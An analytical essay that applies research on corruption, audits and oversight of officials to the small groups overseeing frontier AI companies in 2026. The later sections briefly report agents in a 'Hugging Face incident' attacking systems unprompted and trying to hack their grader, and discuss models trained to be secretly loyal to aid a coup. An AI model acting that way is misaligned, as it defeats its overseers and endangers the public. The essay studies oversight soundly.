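Telling mayors about their risk of being audited may also deter misconduct. In a study by Fonseca and Izumi (2025), summarised by U4, mayors who learned they had a high chance of an audit accumulated 46 per cent less wealth than mayors with a lower chance. But the mayors reported their own wealth, and those who expected an audit had more reason to under-report it.

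These results don't show that audits always work better than training. Misconduct differed by a quarter between financial advisers who had passed different versions of their ethics exam, which is more than the 8 per cent found for audits in Brazil. But the outcomes are too different to compare directly, and only the audit results are based on random selection.

### Who audits the factories of Gujarat

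Auditors can also abuse their position by selling clean reports. Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

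Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 473 plants to either the old system or a new one, which ran for two years.

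| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it could negotiate | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees an audit |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Whether accuracy affected pay | No | Yes, in the second year |

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

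Towards the end of that year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The plants' auditors had reported that 93 per cent met the limit for suspended particles, a type of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

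Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. However, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings at the same plants, so some auditors were still cheating.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. Neither better training nor better screening of firms can explain that. A firm may have sent its most careful employees to the plants where it expected a recheck, but then it was still the incentives that made it do so. (The difference within firms is less certain in the smaller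 set of readings that the colleges rechecked, where p = 0.12.)

Once auditors reported more honestly, plants polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this effect, which shrinks to 0.11 when the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

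Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, as the deterrence condition would predict. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent when it was less than 50 per cent over. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear even from an honest auditor.

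Because every plant in the new system got the whole package, the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The higher fee alone would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, while the fee was only 21,000 rupees higher. An auditor who cared only about money and expected no recheck would have kept the extra fee and continued to invent readings. Rechecks alone might also have failed, because a lenient auditor could still have hoped for more business from grateful plants.

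The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, with software choosing the auditors and plants paying a fixed price. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, academic auditors recheck the work. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether false readings fell statewide. Such figures would be useful because Duflo and colleagues warn that the rechecking staff might eventually start to collude with the auditors.

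### Paying officials more

Ghana roughly doubled police salaries in 2010. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2015) compared the bribes that lorry drivers paid to Ghanaian police with those they paid to other officials in Ghana and to police in Burkina Faso. After the pay rise, Ghanaian police put more effort into collecting bribes and took more money from drivers.

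The deterrence condition can explain why the pay rise failed, but not why bribery increased. An officer who never expects to get caught has no reason to worry about losing a better job. As for the increase, superiors may have demanded more from officers they knew were better paid, or relatives may have expected more help, but these are guesses.

Higher pay seems more useful when someone is checking for corruption. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. Gans-Morse and colleagues conclude from their review that adequate pay seems necessary for controlling corruption but isn't sufficient. An officer who can't feed his family on his salary needs the bribe more and has less to lose if he is dismissed.

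The effect of a pay rise may also depend on who gets it. A World Bank study by Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2021), summarised by U4, found that raising public wages may reduce corruption in countries where those wages are fairly equal but increase it where they are very unequal. The study used existing data rather than a trial, so other differences between countries could explain the result. Still, a government with money for only one pay rise should probably not give it all to senior officials.

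### Extra work for judges, and jobs after office

Private parties can also reward an official without breaking the law. Judges on Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, used to earn extra money by arbitrating private disputes. Law firms had a say in who got this work, and the largest of them also argued cases before the court. One judge earned 3.5 times his judicial salary from arbitration in 1992. A bill to ban the practice reached the Italian Senate in May 2010. The court authorised its last arbitration that September, though the bill did not become law until November 2012.

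Dalla Pellegrina, Garoupa and Grajzl, in *Judges, Out-of-Court Rewards, and In-Court Behavior*, studied 710 cases that big law firms argued before the court between 2006 and 2014. Sixteen judges presided over them, nine of whom had taken arbitration work, and the court assigned cases largely at random. The researchers' main estimates imply these success rates for the big firms:

| Presiding judge | Before the bill | After the bill | Change |
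|---|---|---|---|
| Had arbitrated | 65% | 48% | −17 points |
| Had never arbitrated | 35% | 51% | +16 points |

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues estimate the bill's effect at 33 points, the difference between the two changes. But about half of that comes from the big firms' growing success before judges who had never arbitrated, and it isn't obvious why a ban on arbitration would have helped the firms there. The researchers assume that without the bill, success rates would have risen equally before both groups of judges, and their estimate ranges from 17 to 61 points depending on what they adjust for. The closing of the gap is good evidence that outside work had influenced rulings, but 16 judges are too few to establish by how much.

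The sudden fall after the bill appeared looks like a corrupt exchange that ended once judges expected to lose future appointments. The researchers think instead that judges were repaying firms for past appointments, because judges could still arbitrate after retirement and so still had a reason to please the firms. This argument is weak because judges could stay on the court until they were 72, so a 62-year-old stood to lose ten years of appointments. And a judge who felt indebted for past work would have felt just as indebted after the bill appeared.

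The Italian ban didn't cover work after retirement, and regulators often take jobs with the companies they used to regulate. The prospect of such a job could make a regulator lenient, to please a future employer, or strict, to show off her skills. Research on American officials supports both possibilities. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, were generally tougher if they later joined law firms that defend clients against the agency.

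The difference may come from what future employers want. A law firm wants someone who can win cases, and a lenient government lawyer hasn't shown that she can. A patent examiner who rejects a company's applications has mainly shown the company that she can cause it trouble. A compulsory gap between the government job and the private one therefore seems more useful for officials who grant approvals than for those who prosecute.

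### Leaving officials less to decide

Stricter rules leave officials fewer decisions that a bribe could influence. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 Italian procurement auctions held between 2000 and 2016. According to U4, they found that discretion created more opportunities for corruption but wasn't necessarily a risk when enough firms competed. In Hungary, Szucs (2024) found that when officials could choose contractors freely, the state paid higher prices to less productive firms, and firms with connections to the governing party benefited.

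Rules also have drawbacks. An official who must accept the lowest bid can't favour her cousin, but she also can't reject a builder whose last bridge cracked. And whoever writes the rules gains some of the power she lost. For example, a tender that demands ten years' experience with one brand of asphalt may leave only one firm qualified to bid.

Limiting discretion does even more harm with judges and bank examiners, because institutions appoint them to use their judgment. Suppose a regulator failed every bank with more than 5 per cent of its loans in default and passed all the others. Its examiners would have little opportunity to take bribes, but many banks would soon report 4.9 per cent, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the limit. It would be better to let examiners depart from the rule if they give written reasons, and have someone outside their office review a random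 sample of those departures.

Rules about conduct may also need penalties behind them. Meyer-Sahling and Mikkelsen (2022), as summarised by U4, surveyed Polish civil servants and found that having both a code of ethics and a disciplinary code was associated with fewer perceived kickbacks, but having only one of them was not. The survey recorded only what civil servants believed about kickbacks, and well-run offices may be more likely to have both codes.

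A police force could test whether an ethics course works only alongside surprise checks. It could randomly give a quarter of its stations the course, a quarter surprise checks by people posing as ordinary drivers, a quarter both and the rest neither. If the course reduced misconduct only at stations that also had checks, the force would know not to buy it alone.

### Officials who set their own oversight

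The person who decides how often to audit may have misconduct to hide. Boly and Gillanders studied this problem using a game in Nairobi, with players recruited mainly from the city's university. In each round, a player in the role of a public official received a salary of 1,140 units and a fund of 2,280 units meant for charity. The player could steal 760 units from the fund, and the researchers doubled whatever was left. A player caught stealing lost both the salary and the stolen money for that round.

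In two of the four versions, these players also set the detection probability, from 0 to 30 per cent, at no cost to themselves. Each player was paired with a second official who had his own fund.

| Who could get caught | Detection probability | Share of decisions in which the player stole |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 57% |
| Only the second official | 17.2% on average, chosen by the player | 74% |
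| Both | 10.5% on average, chosen by the player | 74% |
| Both | 30%, fixed by the researchers | 60% |

Players chose a much weaker rule when it applied to them too. Even in rounds when they stole nothing, they set the chance of detection at 12.6 per cent on average, compared with 16.5 per cent when they were exempt. Most players stole in some rounds and not in others, so they may have wanted to keep the option of stealing.

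The fixed 30 per cent detection rate did not reduce theft below its level in the version with no detection. Boly and Gillanders suggest that monitoring may have weakened players' own wish to be honest. A simpler explanation is that stealing still earned more on average. An honest player kept 1,140 units, while a thief had a 70 per cent chance of keeping 1,900, an average of 1,330. Stealing would have remained more profitable until the detection probability reached 40 per cent (760 divided by 1,900). The paper's appendix puts this threshold at 25 per cent, apparently because it treats the 760 units as a third of the salary when they are a third of the fund.

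Players who could set the detection rate also stole more often than those who couldn't. Boly and Gillanders infer that having this power can corrupt people. But each version had only 32 to 34 players in this role, so a few unusually greedy students could have affected the result.

The researchers suggest that exempting rule-makers from their own rules, at least for a time, might lead to stricter rules. For most institutions, this would do more harm than good, because the exempt players stole about three-quarters of the time with no risk of punishment and still set detection for others at little more than half the maximum. Requiring two officials to make a decision together, known as the "four-eyes principle", may not solve the problem either. Boly and Gillanders cite an experiment by Schikora in which it increased corruption.

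An outside body could set the audit rate instead, but officials may try to weaken that body. Campbell and Danar (2025), in case studies from Indonesia that U4 summarises, found that elites had captured anti-corruption reforms and that the bodies meant to enforce them had lost independence. A legislature can make such weakening harder by fixing in law the audit rate, the auditors' budget and a random method of assigning auditors. An official who wants fewer audits would then have to argue for the change in public.

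## What the evidence means for small groups overseeing AI

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely decide how closely anyone checks them, much as some players in the Nairobi game set their own chance of getting caught. Nobody seems to have tested ethics courses, entry tests or rotation on AI overseers, the people with authority to approve, block, audit or direct the development or use of advanced AI. Any conclusions about them from research on police officers, judges or bankers are therefore inferences, and some are weak.

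### Who the overseers are in December 2026

Chief executives and boards make the largest decisions, such as whether to release a new model. At Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, two smaller groups have power over the board. Lichtenberg (2026) describes them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, using the company's October filing to sell shares to the public.

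The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. It has five seats, one of them empty, and its special share carries no claim on profits. The second is a group of seven co-founders, who jointly hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote everyone else, and if only three were left in the group, two would presumably be enough. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses if the number of the seven still in the group stays below three for 90 days.

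Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers fit that description. They are the head of a health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chair and a Harvard physicist.

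Six companies are also appointing new overseers. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

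| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Convene a board committee to check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline, and the pledges are voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

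Embedded evaluators are a newer kind of overseer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give an outside team lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, includes such evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

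Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had already begun to receive this access and would publish its results. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but a model can do serious harm earlier, while only the company is using it. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds whoever does the evaluating.

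### What they could misuse

An overseer can fail in her duties without gaining anything. A director might approve a release despite a worrying test result because a rival is about to launch. An evaluator might soften a finding about people she has lunch with every day, as examiners at the New York Fed seem to have done with banks. Judging from the banks, this sort of capture is probably a more common danger than bribery.

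Something similar may already have happened. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Amodei says that in that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the system that was grading them. If the *Times* is right, the staff responsible for noticing the danger noticed it but couldn't make anyone act.

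A much worse possibility is that a few people use AI to take control of a country, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone seizing a state has needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, a handful of people who controlled the most capable AI might be able to seize power without them.

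Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, then supply it to institutions that don't know. Or the leaders of a company or government could keep the best models to themselves and have vast numbers of copies work on strategy, weapons and hacking. The first two require AI that obeys a particular person, so progress in making models obedient would not remove the danger and might increase it.

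One good objection to this account is that holding a capital city takes soldiers or armed machines, and most armies still consist of people who can refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues can reply that armies are automating and that some seizures of power involve little fighting, but then the danger depends on conditions that don't yet fully hold. Another good objection is that several competing companies have advanced models and none has sole control. That could change if one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main cause of faster progress, but he said this was happening across the industry, so it needn't widen any company's lead.

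In the Hugging Face incident, the agents carried out attacks that nobody had requested. They might therefore be dangerous if a plotter used them, but they would also be unreliable.

The proposed remedies have drawbacks too. Davidson and colleagues want more than one group to have access to the most powerful systems, but each additional group could also misuse them or let someone steal them. And since nobody has yet seized a country in this way, we can't estimate the risk from past cases. The argument seems strong enough to justify precautions with few drawbacks, such as having auditors search models for hidden loyalties.

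Penalties would be a poor precaution against someone taking over a state, because that person would also control the courts and would face a penalty only if the attempt failed. Safeguards therefore have to work before the attempt, for instance by limiting what any one person can order a model to do.

### How far they resemble police officers and bankers

| | Professions that researchers have studied | AI overseers |
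|---|---|---|
| Group size | 98,000 Florida police officers; nearly 1.2 million financial advisers and representatives | Four trustees, seven founders, six METR staff |
| Frequency of decisions | Many small ones, often daily | A few very large ones, with routine checks in between |
| Visibility of harm | A beaten prisoner or cheated client can complain | Harm may appear months later, or only inside the company |
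| Replaceability | An employer can usually hire another officer | Few people have the skills, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders |
| Outside authority | Courts, licensing boards and regulators | Lawsuits and some state laws, but no penalty for breaking the accord |

Some of these differences make AI overseers easier to keep honest. A regulator could afford a thorough background check on every one of them, which no police force could do for 10,000 recruits. Large decisions also tend to be scheduled, so a company could arrange a reminder or a second opinion just beforehand, but nobody can do that for a police officer making decisions at the roadside.

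The lack of outside authority is more serious. The United States has a government centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office. In Pakistan, the state won more often before judges the president had appointed. An AI safety official who answers to the president's staff might likewise go easy on a company the president favours, though this is an inference from judges, whose job is very different.

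### Eight overseers and three clean years

Three years without discovered misconduct among the eight people who oversee a company's models does not prove that they are trustworthy, because the record covers only 24 person-years. If each person has the same independent chance p of misconduct each year, the chance that none of them commits any in that time is (1 − p)²⁴.

| True rate per person-year | Chance of three clean years |
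|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 12% | 5% |

The record therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only annual misconduct rates above roughly 12 per cent per person. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the eight would commit misconduct in a given year is about 63 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, the group would need a clean record for more than 37 years.

This limit assumes that all misconduct is detected. If only half is, the limit rises from about 12 per cent to 23 per cent. Overseers who handle secret information are likely to be harder to catch than most.

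For the same reason, nobody could learn from such a group whether an ethics course works. If four of the eight took a course that halved a misconduct rate of 5 per cent a year, the expected number of incidents over three years would be 0.3 among those four and 0.6 among the untrained four. The most likely result would be no incidents in either group.

A company or regulator could learn more by testing overseers more often. It could plant known faults in some of the safety files they review, much as researchers sent testers posing as customers into Dutch banks. If each of the eight overseers received ten such files a year, three years would provide 240 observations, and a perfect record would put the failure rate below about 1.3 per cent. These tests would measure how carefully overseers check routine files, but would reveal much less about what they would do if a chief executive pressured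 them the night before a launch.

### Five signatures and one source of pressure

A company might require five people to sign before it releases a dangerous model. Suppose each would wrongly sign one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will wrongly sign with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases something sways all five to sign wrongly. Perhaps the chief executive has made it clear that the launch will go ahead, or they all own shares that would fall if it didn't. In the other 95 per cent of cases each signs wrongly about 5.3 per cent of the time, so anyone who checked one signatory's record would still find an error rate of one in ten. The chance that all five sign wrongly is now just over 5 per cent, about 5,000 times the first figure.

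Adding a sixth signatory who was open to the same pressure would hardly change the risk. Replacing one of the five with someone the pressure couldn't reach would lower it to about 0.5 per cent, even if that person still wrongly signed one time in ten.

Anthropic's founders seem more exposed than its trustees to a shared pressure. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, so bad news about a model could cost all seven a lot of money at once. Their pledges to give away 80 per cent of their equity reduce this pressure but don't remove it. The trustees' special share gives them no such stake, but they may all depend on the same managers for information, so a misleading briefing could sway the whole Trust.

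It would also be safer to require several people to approve a release but allow one or two to halt it. If a company needs five signatures to stop a model, and each person has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one refuses and the model isn't stopped.

### Which methods have what they need

Ethics training did best when newcomers had to pass a demanding exam on settled rules, as American financial advisers did. Embedded evaluators are newcomers, but they have few settled rules to learn. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Someone has to write those standards before anyone can teach them. Founders and chief executives are not newcomers, and nobody can require them to pass an exam. Generalizing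 from advisers to evaluators is reasonable, since both do technical work under rules, but the evidence hardly applies to the people who run the companies.

A short oath before each major decision looks more practical. In the online tax game, the oaths that worked best came just before players had a chance to cheat, and one could be added to a release decision with little effort. But those players stood to gain only small sums, so we can't safely infer that the same words would restrain someone with billions of dollars at stake.

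Training people to step in when a colleague does wrong depends on having honest colleagues and a boss who tolerates interruption. AI companies may well have honest colleagues, but it is doubtful that a boss would tolerate being stopped himself. By inference, this training would help most among evaluators of equal rank. In New Jersey, however, police officers who felt more ready to intervene did not use less force.

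Screening suits small groups because a body with five seats can reject many good candidates and still fill every seat, and people eminent enough to be considered usually have long public records. But nobody has shown that any test predicts how people behave with this much power. Honest students in the Swiss experiments seemed to worsen as much as others when they gained power, and even the fairly good test in the earlier example left a committee of eight with a 15 per cent chance of including an abuser. If those results carry over, which is uncertain, companies should review overseers regularly and not rely on how they seemed when appointed.

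Rotation needs a large pool of people to break up corrupt ties, but few people can evaluate advanced AI, and many of them know each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rotating METR's staff from one company to another would leave those ties in place.

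Rotation could still work in its other way, because a successor may find what the last person hid. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, so one organisation could take over from another and repeat some of its tests. The Argentine loan officers reported more honestly as a handover approached, and federal bank supervisors were tougher than the state teams they alternated with. Evaluators might respond similarly, but this is an inference from people who rated loans and banks on fixed scales, which evaluators don't yet have.

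Audits have the best field record of these methods, but more of the conditions they need are missing here than for any other method. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform that made audits there more honest. No one has to repeat the auditor's tests or penalise a company that fails them. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so it faces the same temptation as the players in Nairobi.

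Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's plans. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race whose pace he would help set. This objection applies to any company leader, however honest, and is a good reason to let someone else choose the auditor.

To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is better than the accord alone, but Anthropic still chose its evaluators, and EconoTimes reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Some redaction is necessary because a full report could help someone build a weapon. But US bank examiners complained that their managers had deleted findings without consulting them, which suggests that an evaluator could face the same problem. Anthropic could give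 the unredacted report to an outside body that can keep it confidential.

Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund it independently. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make it. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a levy on all six companies would come closer to Gujarat's reform. But with so few qualified evaluators, random assignment would still often send the same people back to the same company.

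Gyges goes further and argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The last point is the most serious. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors have legal powers, and David Beim's team still found the New York Fed's supervisors deferential and passive. Evaluators who are as close to a company but have no legal powers are probably more at risk of capture.

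Gyges's conclusion is too strong. METR intends to publish its results, and a critical report could seriously damage a company that is selling shares to the public. If Anthropic ended METR's access after such a report, people would notice. Small concessions that never appear in the published version are a greater danger, so it matters that someone outside repeats the work.

Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they are evaluating. As with patent examiners and government lawyers, how this affects their evaluations probably depends on what the future employer wants. An AI company presumably wants evaluators who are good at finding faults, which would encourage toughness, but it may also want people who are easy to work with. Until someone collects data on where evaluators go next, a compulsory gap before they can join a company they have evaluated would be a sensible precaution.

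### When safety staff resign

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, which covered his departure, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

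Resignations can warn outsiders who can't otherwise see inside a company. Financial advisers with more ethics training were more likely to leave firms before scandals became public. This suggests that departures of safety staff could be an early sign of trouble at an AI company. This sign is noisy because people also leave for better jobs or after quarrels, and we can learn little from two well-known cases about how many others left or why.

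Departures also change who remains. Suppose a safety team has 20 members, 12 of whom would refuse to sign a misleading report. Six of those 12 resign, along with one of the other eight. Of the 13 who remain, only six would refuse. If the company picks three members at random to sign the report, the chance that all three would sign rises from about 5 to 12 per cent. New recruits could restore the balance, but scrupulous people who take Bengio's advice won't apply.

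Whether a worried employee should leave therefore depends on what she could do by staying. If she can block a release or speak to an outside evaluator, her resignation removes a safeguard. If managers ignore her, as they reportedly ignored staff at OpenAI, she loses little by leaving and may be more useful as a public witness. Bengio's advice fits the second case better, but an employee may not know which case she is in until she objects to something.

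Some employees have spoken up without leaving. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for the ability to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which made it safer to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of whether these employees would oppose their own employers over a particular launch.

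Embedded evaluators could reduce the loss when people resign. Anthropic says the evaluators can speak directly to employees, so they could also interview everyone who leaves a safety team, ask whether the company had overruled or ignored a warning, and publish how many said yes. The company would have to release former staff from any promise of silence that prevented them from answering, and let the evaluators contact them without going through their old managers.
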